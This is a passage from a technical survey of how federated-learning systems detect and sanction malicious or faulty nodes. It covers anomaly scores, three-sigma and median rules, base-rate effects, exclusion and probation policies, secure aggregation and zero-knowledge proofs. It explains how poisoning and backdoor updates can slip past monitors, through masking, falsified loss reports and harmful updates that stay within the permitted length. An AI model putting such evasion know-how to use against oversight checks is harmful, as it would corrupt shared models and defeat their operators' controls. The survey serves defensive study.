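Malicious nodes raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so this threshold becomes less sensitive as their number grows. With four nodes at 5 and six at 1, τ would be about 6.5 and the monitor would flag none of them. Hallaji and colleagues assume only that fewer than half of the nodes are malicious, but they tested FedNIA with 2 to 20 per cent of 50 nodes malicious. Within that range, its models remained more accurate than those of the other defences they tried, under both general damage and backdoors.

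Two things weaken this result. Hallaji and colleagues describe their data as non-IID, but they gave each node an equal random share of one dataset, and such shares usually look much the same. They also report the final models' accuracy, which doesn't measure how many honest nodes the monitor discarded. A more basic problem is that the monitor uses the current shared model as its standard of normality, so poisoning that got through in earlier rounds would distort that standard.

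Lyu and colleagues examined how uneven data affect activations. They used a small set of real examples instead of noise and measured the distances between the activations of different nodes' models. With IID data, two honest models were usually closer to each other than an honest model was to a malicious one. With non-IID data, these distances were harder to tell apart, though generally still separable. Their method, GeminiGuard, therefore first clusters the models by their parameters and removes those that fit no cluster, then scores the rest by the distances between their activations.

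### Predicting a node's next update

A monitor can also compare a node with itself. This is the idea behind the detector that Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, proposed. As *FedRecover* (2022) describes it, the coordinator predicts each node's update from the node's earlier ones and flags the node if the real updates disagree with the predictions in several rounds. The prediction relies on an honest node's updates changing in a regular way as the shared model moves:

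predicted update(t) = update(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

Here w is the shared model, and H describes how strongly an update responds to each change in w. For a model with 1.66 million parameters, H would have about 2.8 trillion entries, so the coordinator never constructs it in full. It uses a standard technique called L-BFGS to approximate the effect of H from recent changes.

If the model has a single parameter, H is just a number. Suppose H is −0.2, a node's last update was 1.0 and the shared model has since moved by 1.0. The node's next update is then predicted to be 0.8. If the node sends 0.82, the disagreement is 0.02, but if it sends −1.5, the disagreement is 2.3. For the hospital that sent 6.0, the prediction is 5.8. If it now sends 5.7, the disagreement is 0.1, so the hospital is nearly as predictable as the others and the monitor has no basis for flagging it as unusual.

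*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious nodes during training and attributes this to non-IID data, even though this design should suit such data. One likely reason is that FLDetector uses the same H for every node, whereas a hospital with different patients may respond differently when the model changes. *FedRecover* includes a test of a shared H for rebuilding a model after an attack, and the rebuilt model could be little better than random guessing.

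Dou and colleagues also tested FLDetector on nodes that each had images from only three classes. It classified 72 to 92 per cent of the nodes correctly, depending on the attack. Flagging no nodes would have been correct for 70 per cent. From a separate test, they conclude that FLDetector performs worse when data are highly uneven, but the setting they call most uneven is IID by their own definition, so the three-class test is the more reliable guide.

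A node can also be predictable without being honest or accurate. A hospital with a miscalibrated scanner may send updates that are wrong in the same way every time, and these would match its record. *SecureAFL* (2026), a method for training in which nodes report at different times, illustrates a related problem. The coordinator predicts the missing updates, and predictions based on a malicious node's past updates are still harmful.

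Gupta et al. (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, combine a short and a long history of each node's updates to find both malicious and unreliable nodes. They report success with up to 47.5 per cent of the nodes malicious and 10 per cent unreliable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes identifying malicious nodes after an attack, using models saved during training and an input that the attacker targeted. In the paper's experiments, this method classified all or nearly all nodes correctly, but by then the attack has already damaged the model.

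Every method of this kind needs a history, which doesn't exist in the first round. SecureAFL shortens any update above a set length in that round and begins its checks in the next. Phones never build up a history, because the coordinator can't recognise a phone that has taken part before. Records make more sense for a fixed group of hospitals.

### Watching the losses that nodes report

Storing past updates takes a lot of space. Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, published in January, keep little more than one number per node. Each node reports its training loss ℓ along with its update, and the monitor computes the relative change since the previous round:

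Δ(t) = |ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)| / (ℓ(t−1) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The monitor flags a node if Δ is above an upper threshold, because the loss has jumped, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a node if Δ is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, because the node has stopped learning too early and may be idle. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5, the monitor would not flag a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.8 (Δ = 0.1), but it would flag a rise from 1.0 to 3.0 (Δ = 2) and a fall from 2.0 to 1.999 (Δ = 0.0005).

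A flagged node stays in training but has less weight for a few rounds. With five nodes, cutting one node's weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers its share of the average from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent.

The weak point is that the coordinator can't check the reported loss, because the node computes it on private data. Bhaskar and colleagues included a node that misreported its loss in a test where five nodes trained a model to recognise handwritten digits over 20 rounds. The model reached 84 per cent accuracy with the monitor and 41 per cent with plain averaging. But the false reports jumped suddenly, which is the pattern the monitor is designed to detect, so the test provides little evidence that it can detect false reports that look ordinary.

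The figure of 41 per cent is also puzzling, because plain averaging doesn't use the reported losses, so a false report alone could not have harmed that model. The malicious node's updates were probably harmful too, but the description of the attack mentions only the reports. The experiment is also too small to support firm conclusions, with only one malicious node among five.

*Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* notes that a related approach, in which nodes test the shared model on their own data and report the results, also works only if the reports are genuine. Loss-trend monitoring is therefore most useful for finding faulty nodes, whose operators have no reason to lie, and offers only weak protection on its own against malicious ones. The coordinator could measure the losses itself, but it would again need data to do so.

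### What each method requires

| Method | What the coordinator must know or have | What it must store | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | About 100 clean examples that resemble the nodes' data | The examples | Honest updates point roughly the same way as the reference update |
| SafeFL | No real data | The first 25 or 30 shared models, then 100 synthetic examples | Honest nodes form the largest cluster in the early rounds |
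| FedNIA | No real data, but a suitable λ | The autoencoder | The current shared model is sound and fewer than half of the nodes are malicious |
| FLDetector | Which node sent each earlier update | Past updates and shared models | Honest updates change predictably, in much the same way for all nodes |
| Loss-trend monitoring | Each node's reported loss and suitable thresholds | The last loss and a counter for each node | Nodes report their losses truthfully, or misreport them conspicuously |

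## Turning scores into alarms, exclusions and readmissions

Most of the monitors described so far give each node a score. The operator must then choose the score at which the monitor flags a node, and decide what happens to the node afterwards. FedNIA sets its threshold at the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation. A common version of this rule uses three standard deviations.

### The three-sigma rule

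The three-sigma rule treats any value more than three standard deviations (σ, or sigma) from the mean as an outlier. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 99.7 per cent of values lie within that distance.

In the example with updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 6.0, the mean is 2.04 and σ is 1.98. The fifth update is only 2.0 standard deviations from the mean, so the monitor doesn't flag it. It would not flag an update of 6,000 either, because the extreme value inflates σ as fast as it moves away from the mean. Suppose that n − 1 nodes send x and one sends x + d. Then

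mean = x + d/n

distance of the outlier from the mean = d(n − 1)/n

σ = d√(n − 1)/n

The distance divided by σ is √(n − 1), whatever d is. This is the highest score a lone outlier among n values can reach: 2 for five nodes and 3 for ten. Many programs compute a slightly larger σ, which lowers the limit. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) give the lower limits as 1.79 for five values and 2.85 for ten in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality control. With either formula, the three-sigma rule can't flag any node in a group of fewer than 11.

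In large groups, a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean flags too many honest nodes. A single value from a normal distribution has a 0.135 per cent chance of reaching that threshold, but Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that the largest of 100 values has a 12.6 per cent chance. The monitor would therefore raise a false alarm in about one round in eight with 100 honest nodes, and in about three rounds in four with 1,000.

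Several outliers can also hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of ten measurements, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values are obviously out of place, yet they lie only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations from the mean. Testing the most extreme value first and continuing only if it is flagged as an outlier doesn't solve the problem. NIST describes a dataset with three outliers in which that procedure stops at the first step and reports none.

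Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a score that uses medians instead:

M = 0.6745 · (x − median) / MAD

MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median, and the factor 0.6745 puts M on roughly the same scale as ordinary standard deviations. In the five-node example, the median is 1.1 and the distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 4.9, so the MAD is 0.1. The fifth node scores about 33, far above the recommended cut-off of 3.5, while the others all score between -1.35 and 1.35. The two large measurements in the handbook's example score about 26 each. The method tolerates bad values until they make up nearly half of the data. It fails if more than half of the nodes send the same value, because the MAD is then zero.

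Even a score of 33 is not proof of malice. Iglewicz and Hoaglin accept loose rules for marking values for investigation but want a formal, conservative rule for discarding any. A monitor could follow this advice with two cut-offs, a low one for raising an alarm and a higher one for excluding the node.

### A monitor in two stages

Attacks may be absent from most rounds, and a method that discards updates in every round then wastes honest work. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, therefore designed a monitor, CustodianFL, that removes nodes only after a first check has found something suspicious. Han and colleagues presented it at a security workshop in San Diego in February 2026. It works on the models that the nodes send back:

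1. The coordinator computes the cosine similarity between each node's model and the previous shared model, and between the node's model and the one that the same node sent a round earlier.
2. If no similarity is below a threshold γ, the coordinator averages all the models. If even one is below γ, the second stage begins and covers every node.
3. The coordinator measures how far each model lies from the previous shared model. This distance is the length of the node's update.
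4. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these distances and leaves out every model whose distance exceeds μ + λσ.

The second stage always runs in the first round, when there is no earlier model for comparison. To save computation, both stages use only the model's second-to-last layer. In one test model, that layer has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. CustodianFL can give the nodes a cryptographic proof that the coordinator ran the check correctly.

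Han and colleagues prove a limit on how often the second stage flags an honest node:

probability ≤ e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

For λ = 3 this is 0.0015, or about one honest node in 680. The proof assumes that the distances follow a normal distribution. Han and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities are approximately normal, and they expect the approximation to hold especially well with 30 or more nodes. The claim about 30 nodes is doubtful, because more nodes make μ and σ easier to estimate but don't change the shape of the distribution. If a tenth of the hospitals have unusual patients, a tenth of the distances may be large however many hospitals take part.

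The limit is also much weaker at the setting Han and colleagues chose. They tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 3 on ten nodes, four of them malicious, and 0.5 worked best. At that value the limit is 70 per cent, and the actual probability under a normal distribution is 31 per cent. So if all ten nodes are honest and the second stage runs anyway, it removes about three of them.

Masking explains why such a low λ was necessary. If four of ten nodes send equally distant models and the other six send equally close ones, the four lie 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is the highest that all four can be at once. A monitor with λ above 1.16 must therefore miss at least one of them. With λ = 3, a monitor can't flag any node in a group of ten.

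In one test at λ = 0.5, four malicious nodes sent random models for 100 rounds, and the monitor caught all 400 without flagging an honest node. The malicious models had raised μ and σ, which put the threshold safely above the honest distances. In a round without an attack, nothing raises the threshold, so honest nodes can be flagged if the first stage gives a false alarm. With γ = 0.5, that stage was right at least 93 per cent of the time. If it were wrong in 7 of 100 attack-free rounds, the second stage would discard about 21 of 1,000 honest contributions. This loss is modest, mainly because each removal lasts only one round.

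Han and colleagues also compared CustodianFL with five other methods, including MultiKrum and FoolsGold, on a group with one malicious node in ten. CustodianFL produced the most accurate models, which came close to those trained without an attack. It also worked well with up to 100 nodes and when attacks came in only some of the rounds. These comparisons, like those for FedNIA, measure only model accuracy.

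### When malicious nodes are rare

Whether a flagged node is likely to be malicious depends heavily on how many malicious nodes there are. This is why precision was only about 15 per cent in the earlier example, where 10 malicious nodes trained alongside 1,000 honest ones. In general, if p is the share of malicious nodes, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR]

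The table keeps the false negative rate at 10 per cent:

| Share of nodes that are malicious | Precision with a 5% false positive rate | Precision with a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Researchers often test monitors under the conditions of the first row. If only 1 per cent of all nodes were malicious, a monitor with the same error rates would be wrong about most of the nodes it flagged. Finding every attacker would raise its precision only from 15 to 17 per cent, whereas a tenfold cut in false positives would raise it to 65 per cent.

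Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and he expected that people would ignore the alarms.

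### How common malicious nodes are

Estimates of the share of nodes an attacker could practically control differ by a factor of up to several hundred. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) criticise research that assumes attackers control 25 or even 50 per cent of the nodes. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 per cent practical for an attacker who falsifies training data and 0.01 per cent for one who alters updates. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) puts the practical limit at 5 per cent and calls 40 per cent impractically high.

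Both are judgements about what an attacker could manage, not counts of malicious nodes in a running system. What an attacker can manage depends heavily on the cost of each identity. In a system with about 3,400 nodes, *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) puts the cost of reaching a 5 per cent malicious share at $179 with newly registered fake nodes and $17,000 with compromised real ones. An estimate for real users' phones therefore can't be applied to an open network where registration is cheap.

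Percentages also mean little in small groups. If ten hospitals train a model together, the share of malicious nodes is either zero or at least 10 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues think zero is much more likely, because contracts bind such organisations and professionals maintain their software.

For phones, the low estimates of the malicious share weaken the case for excluding any of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that when 1 per cent of nodes were malicious, robust aggregation kept the loss of accuracy below 1 per cent in most settings. Limiting the length of updates protected the model as well as more elaborate methods did. In one of their tests of plain averaging, altered updates from 0.01 per cent of nodes reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent, which makes it harder to accept their description of plain averaging as highly robust at practical shares. Their experiments cover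 only attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't show that limiting the length of updates is enough against backdoors.

### From a flag to a sanction

Operators can choose among several sanctions for a flagged node. CustodianFL ignores a flagged node for one round. The loss-trend monitor of Bhaskar and colleagues lowers the node's weight for a few rounds. An operator could also suspend the node for longer or ban it permanently.

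The choice of exclusion rule matters most to honest nodes, because small error rates add up over many rounds. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags an honest node with a probability of 0.5 per cent per round, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting through 100 rounds without a flag is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. If one flag means a ban, the monitor removes on average about 39 per cent of the honest nodes within 100 rounds.

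The next table compares four sanctions over 100 rounds. It assumes that a malicious node attacks in every round it takes part in and that the monitor misses it 10 per cent of the time.

| Sanction after one flag | Average loss for an honest node, in rounds of work | Harmful updates that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the update in that round | 0.5 | 10 |
| Cut the node's weight to a tenth for five rounds | About 2 | The equivalent of about 10 |
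| Suspend the node for ten rounds | About 5 | About 1 |
| Ban the node | About 22 | 0.1 |

Suspension removes most of the harm at less than a quarter of the cost of a ban. A ban is less effective than the table suggests when a new identity costs about a dollar, as in the calculation for fake nodes, because a banned attacker can rejoin under a new one. An honest hospital that the monitor bans by mistake cannot rejoin this way, since it has no second identity.

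Operators can reduce wrongful bans by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that, in computer networks, acting on every alarm wastes effort when attackers are rare, but a detector is useless if nobody acts on its alarms. It proposes waiting-time policies to address this. In a training run, the operator might divide the rounds into blocks of ten and ban a node only after three flags in one block. With the error rates above, this would remove about one honest node in 7,000 over 100 rounds, instead of 39 per cent. A node that attacked in every round would get its third flag after three or four rounds on average. While waiting, the coordinator could still ignore each flagged update.

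All of these figures assume that errors are independent from round to round, which is optimistic. A monitor that flags the hospital with the rare disease in one round will probably flag it in the next, because its patients are the same, so three flags are hardly better evidence than one. If the monitor flags the same 0.5 per cent of honest nodes in every round, a ban after one flag removes only those honest nodes, but ignoring flagged nodes one round at a time also excludes them from every round.

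### When monitoring should begin

Early in training, honest models differ widely and change quickly, so a monitor can easily mistake an honest node for a malicious one. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, tested whether it helps to wait. Their coordinator checked each node's model on a small dataset of its own and treated a node as unreliable if its errors did not decrease over time. Ten nodes trained a model to read handwritten digits, with a fixed set of malicious nodes attacking throughout. The researchers compared the model's accuracy after 58 rounds:

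| Start of detection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 72% |
| After 10 rounds | 82% |
| After 40 rounds | 78% |
| Never | 75% |

Starting the monitor immediately was worse than having no monitor. Al Mallah and colleagues ran six such tests, using two image datasets and three attack patterns. In five of the tests, no other starting time did better than a delay of ten rounds. In the sixth, a delay of 40 rounds did slightly better. The right delay will differ from one system to another, and three starting times are too few to locate it precisely.

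Al Mallah and colleagues prefer a monitor that removes some honest nodes to one that misses malicious ones. This made sense in their experiment, where every node had a copy of the same training data, so the others could easily replace a lost one. It would be a poor rule for hospitals with different patients, because removing an honest hospital could lose data that the others don't have.

Waiting also leaves the model exposed. Han and colleagues tested CustodianFL from the first round because attackers may strike at any time. SafeFL has some protection from the start because it clusters the nodes while it collects models for its test data. With any monitor, an operator could use robust aggregation in the first rounds while recording scores, and impose sanctions only later. The recorded scores would also show how widely honest nodes' scores vary, which helps in choosing the cut-off.

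### How a node earns its way back

CustodianFL readmits nodes automatically, since every node starts the next round on the same terms as before. After a longer suspension, the operator needs some reason to believe that the node has changed. One possibility is a probation period in which the node trains and sends updates as usual and the monitor scores them, but the coordinator doesn't use them. If the node must pass ten rounds in a row, an honest node that the monitor wrongly flags in 0.5 per cent of rounds passes probation 95 per cent of the time. A node that keeps attacking, and that the monitor misses in 10 per cent of rounds, has a one in ten billion chance of passing.

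Probation uses computing power and contributes nothing to the shared model, so paid participants may be unwilling to do it. It also tests only how a node behaves while on probation. Gradually raising a readmitted node's weight over several rounds limits the damage if the node starts attacking again.

Monitors that compare a node with its own past have an extra difficulty when a node returns, because its record is out of date. For nodes that don't take part in every round, Han and colleagues suggest comparing the new model with the latest shared model if the node's last one is too old. This works for an ordinary node, but an unusual node's models resemble its own earlier models more than they resemble the shared model, so it loses the comparison that would have favoured it.

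The evidence a node needs for readmission depends on why the monitor flagged it. A hospital with a miscalibrated scanner can fix it, and its scores should then return to normal. The hospital with the rare disease has nothing to fix, so its updates will look just as unusual after the suspension. It will fail probation every time unless someone examines evidence from outside the training run and changes how the monitor treats the hospital.

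## Checking encrypted updates, and proving that the check was honest

Except for loss-trend monitoring, the monitors described so far read each node's update or model. This weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, because an update can reveal information about the data used to compute it. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) notes that in some settings an observer can even reconstruct training examples from an update. Some systems therefore hide individual updates from the coordinator and reveal only their sum.

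### How secure aggregation hides an update

The cryptographic method that does this is called secure aggregation. In one common version, every pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, the mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose nodes A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share −15, and B and C share 30. In each pair, the node whose letter comes first adds the mask:

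| Node | Update | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | + 40 − 15 | 26.0 |
| B | 1.1 | − 40 + 30 | −8.9 |
| C | 6.0 | + 15 − 30 | −9.0 |
| Sum | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, which makes every masked value equally likely. If a node drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Without B, for example, the coordinator would get 17.0 from A and C instead of 7.0. Practical versions therefore include a way to remove the leftover masks.

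The coordinator can calculate the average, 2.7, but can't see that C sent 6.0. It would receive the same sum if all three nodes had sent 2.7. Krum therefore can't measure the distances between updates, FLTrust can't compare each update with its reference, and FLDetector can't track what each node sent. The coordinator can't take a median either, although researchers have developed other robust rules that don't need individual updates.

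### Testing overlapping groups

The coordinator can still look for malicious nodes if it runs secure aggregation on several overlapping groups and compares the results. A method called FedGT introduced this idea to federated learning, and Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, extend it. They illustrate it with five nodes in three groups. With the updates from the earlier example (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 6.0), the coordinator would see these sums:

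| Group | Nodes | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5 | 8.3 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 8.2 | 2.73 |

Groups 2 and 3 look abnormal and group 1 doesn't. Only node 5 belongs to both abnormal groups and not to the normal one, so if exactly one node is malicious, it is node 5. Every node belongs to a different combination of groups, so three tests can find any one malicious node among five. In real training, the coordinator tests each group's combined model on a separate dataset, so it needs suitable data, as FLTrust does.

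Two malicious nodes are harder to find. Nodes 1 and 2 together would spoil all three groups, but so would node 4 alone. FedGT estimates how likely each node is to be malicious given the test results. If it were set up to treat malicious nodes as rare, it would probably flag node 4, which is honest in this case.

The group sums also reveal more than a single total would. Subtracting the second sum from the third gives −0.1, the difference between the updates of nodes 1 and 2. FedGT's groups are designed so that the coordinator can't derive any single update from the group sums of one round, but this guarantee doesn't cover other sums. If the coordinator excludes node 5 and asks the remaining four for their total, which is 4.2, it can subtract group 1's sum of 3.1 to get node 2's update, 1.1. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn of a similar leak between rounds, which they leave to future work. Late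 in training a node's model hardly changes, so sums from differently composed groups in successive rounds may together expose it.

Their best method, multi-round QI, compares groups both within a round and with those of neighbouring rounds. If one group's model improves more than another's, its members gain a point and the other group's members lose one. Members of a group whose model doesn't improve also lose a point. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested this with 15 nodes over 20 rounds, with 1, 3, 5 or 7 nodes training on false labels. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious nodes found and is 1 for a perfect monitor. The table gives the range over the four numbers of malicious nodes:

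| Data | Multi-round QI | Multi-round FedGT | Cosine similarity, without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, IID | 0.97–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, non-IID | 0.72–0.88 | 0.42–0.70 | 0.38–0.74 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 0.80–0.91 | 0.59–0.90 | 0.68–1.00 |

On the non-IID photographs, QI did better than a detector that could read every node's model. That detector was simple, so the result doesn't show that detection works as well with encryption as without it. With 7 malicious nodes out of 15, some methods did worse than flagging every node, which would give an F1 score of 0.64. FedGT scored 0.59 on skin lesions, and cosine similarity scored 0.38 on photographs. QI's results also varied a good deal between repetitions, especially with only one malicious node.

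Xhemrishi and colleagues report no running times. The extra communication depends on how many groups each node belongs to. In the five-node example, the nodes send nine masked updates instead of five, and three of the nine come from node 4.

### Proving that an update obeys a rule

A node can also keep its update hidden and use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a verifier that a statement about the update is true, without revealing anything else about it. If the statement is false, the node has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

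The statement usually concerns length. If the update has entries x₁ to x_d and the operator sets a limit B, the node proves that

x₁² + … + x_d² ≤ B

Mishra and colleagues describe several systems that check encrypted updates. RoFL and ACORN add length checks to secure aggregation with a single coordinator, and EIFFeL supports more general rules. PINE, which VeilFL uses, divides the work between two coordinators. To send the update (3, 4), a node might pick the random numbers (17, −60) for the first coordinator and send the remainder, (−14, 64), to the second. Neither coordinator can learn anything about the update from its share alone. Each coordinator adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of all the updates. The node also sends each coordinator part of a proof, and the two exchange messages to check that the update's squared length, 25, is within the limit.

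The proof must account for numbers that wrap around to 0 when they reach a fixed limit, which could let a long update pass as a short one. If the limit were 101, for example, the update (10, 1) would have a squared length of 10² + 1² = 101, which becomes 0. PINE includes a check that prevents this.

The two coordinators learn only the total and whether each update passed, unless they collude, in which case they can add the shares together and read everything. Messages also get longer. In VeilFL's tests with 1,000 parameters, the two private messages were 16,000 and 2,048 bytes, compared with 4,000 bytes for the plain update at four bytes per number. Mishra and colleagues' timings do not include computing the length proof.

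A proof that an update is within a length limit does not show what the model will learn from it. Suppose the limit in the one-parameter example is a length of 1.5. The fifth node can no longer send 6.0, but it can send −1.5, which lowers the average from 1.05 to 0.54. This nearly halves the model's step, yet the node's proof is valid. An idle node can send an update of 0 and truthfully prove that it is within the limit. An update that plants a backdoor may also be short enough. Mishra and colleagues therefore exclude harmful updates of permitted length from the threats that VeilFL addresses.

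### Running the monitor on trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Nodes can encrypt their updates for a program in this area. The program decrypts them, runs the monitor and releases only the result. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) mentions SEAR, a 2021 system that carries out robust aggregation this way.

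The main advantage of running the monitor in a protected area of a chip is that it can use any scoring method, since it sees the updates unencrypted. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and the nodes can check this signature before they send anything. If the manufacturer's design is sound, the signature proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these protected areas by observing timing or memory use, so the protection is weaker than that of a mathematical proof. Operators also need processors with this feature, and the people who run the nodes have to trust the manufacturer.

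### VeilFL: linking faults before naming the node

In some consortia, even the fact that a member took part in a round is sensitive. Anonymous credentials let a node prove that it is registered without showing which registered node it is. But if the coordinators reject five updates, they can't tell whether five nodes each made one mistake or one node made five. A permanent pseudonym would solve this but would make every node traceable. Revealing a node's identity after one fault would be harsh, since an update can be too long by accident.

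VeilFL, the system that Mishra and colleagues propose, therefore first links faults to an unknown node and names the node only if they accumulate. It works as follows:

1. A node picks a secret number u and registers with an issuer. The issuer gives it a credential and stores its name under a code derived from u, the directory handle.
2. In each round, the node derives a pseudonym from u and a base number that changes every round. It also encrypts a second code, the tracing handle, and proves in zero knowledge that the credential, the pseudonym and the encrypted handle all contain the same u.
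3. The two coordinators set aside any node that has made two different submissions in the round, which would show as a repeated pseudonym. They check the length of the remaining updates with PINE.
4. If an update fails the check or a node has submitted twice, both coordinators sign a fault record and enter it in a public log.
5. A tracing committee decrypts the tracing handle in the fault record. The log can now count the faults under that handle, but nobody knows whose it is.
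6. When the count reaches a number q, fixed in advance, a separate committee converts the tracing handle into the directory handle, and the issuer looks up the name.

An example with small numbers shows how one secret can produce all these codes. Suppose everyone computes with remainders after division by 23, and the node's secret is u = 3. With a base of 3 in one round and 4 in the next, its pseudonyms are 3³ = 27, which leaves 4, and 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. Its tracing handle is 2³ = 8. The second committee has a secret of 5 and publishes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. At registration, the node raises 9 to the power of its secret to get its directory handle, 9³ = 729, which leaves 16. If the committee later raises the tracing handle to the power of 5, it gets 8⁵ = 32,768, which also leaves 16, the directory handle. Anyone could find u in this example by trying every possibility, but real systems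 use groups so large that this is infeasible.

Updates that pass are never opened and stay anonymous, even if the same node is later identified for other faults. The added processing time and data are small. On one processor core, creating a submission took 2.11 milliseconds and checking it took 3.01, or 1.86 per submission in batches of 1,000. Each submission grew by 1,248 bytes. When five of nine committee members had to cooperate, linking a fault took 3.97 milliseconds and identifying a node took 4.27. These times exclude training, network delays and the length proof.

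VeilFL punishes only the two kinds of fault that it can establish, so it never records a fault against a node that poisons the model with updates of permitted length. Mishra and colleagues also assume that nobody registers false identities or lends out a credential.

The proof that nobody can pin a fault on an honest node assumes that both coordinators follow the protocol. The public log doesn't have the private messages, so it can't repeat the length check and relies on the two coordinators' signatures. If both coordinators lied, they could build up a record of faults against an honest node. The second committee must also enforce the limit q itself, because the mathematics doesn't prevent it from converting a handle after a single fault. Enough dishonest members could therefore name a node early.

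### Proving that the coordinator applied the exclusion rule

A coordinator might leave out an honest competitor's update, use a different threshold from the agreed one or publish a model that isn't the average of the accepted updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a method that lets anyone check for all three. The coordinator still sees every update unencrypted, but other nodes and outside auditors don't.

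The method relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment hides a number, and its author can't later claim that it contained a different one. Commitments can also be added without opening them. Commitments to 3 and 4, for example, combine into a commitment to 7, so anyone can work out a commitment to the sum of all the updates. A round then has four stages:

1. Each node scales its update to length 1. It publishes a signed commitment to every entry and to the original length, and sends the numbers themselves to the coordinator.
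2. The coordinator adds up the scaled updates to form a reference and computes each node's cosine similarity to it.
3. It excludes every node below a public threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths.
4. It publishes the new model with zero-knowledge proofs that the similarities, the exclusions and the average are all correct.

The verifier uses all of the round's signed commitments to build the statement to be proved, so the proof fails if the coordinator leaves out a node's submission.

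Division and square roots are expensive to prove, so Lesaignoux and colleagues rewrite the comparison. Write r for the reference, w for a node's scaled update, r · w for the sum of the products of their entries and T for the threshold. Because w has length 1, the condition cos(r, w) ≥ T is equivalent to

(r · w)² ≥ T² · ‖r‖² and r · w ≥ 0

The second part is necessary because squaring removes the sign. Without it, an update with a similarity of −0.95 would pass a threshold of 0.9.

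The published proofs don't reveal which nodes the coordinator excluded, or how many. This keeps useful feedback from attackers, but an excluded hospital never finds out either, so it has no reason to recalibrate its scanner and can't appeal. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention that publishing the exclusions would simplify the proofs but expose information about the nodes.

At the scales they tested, the coordinator took minutes to generate the proofs, verifiers took minutes to check them, and the data took up hundreds of megabytes. Most of the computation and data grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the number of parameters. If ten hospitals trained McMahan and colleagues' small image model, they would publish 16.6 million commitments per round, which would fill at least 465 megabytes at 28 bytes or more each. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider such demands acceptable for groups of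 organisations that train on medical scans, where collecting the data takes much longer than a round. Phones could hardly manage them. In the basic version, a coordinator that colludes with a node could also accept an update that the node had not scaled properly. An extra proof from each node prevents this, but checking these proofs takes a lot of computation when there are many nodes.

CustodianFL, Han and colleagues' two-stage monitor, produces far smaller proofs. Each proof is 128 bytes long and takes the same time to check, however large the computation. Han and colleagues chose this type of proof because the nodes, which may have little computing power, do the checking. The coordinator could generate other types faster, but those proofs are longer.

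They also replace some computations with easier checks. To show that x is the square root of y, rounded down, the coordinator supplies x and proves that x² ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)². For y = 10 and x = 3, this gives 9 ≤ 10 ≤ 16. To show that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, it checks that A(Bv) equals Cv for a random list of numbers v. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass.

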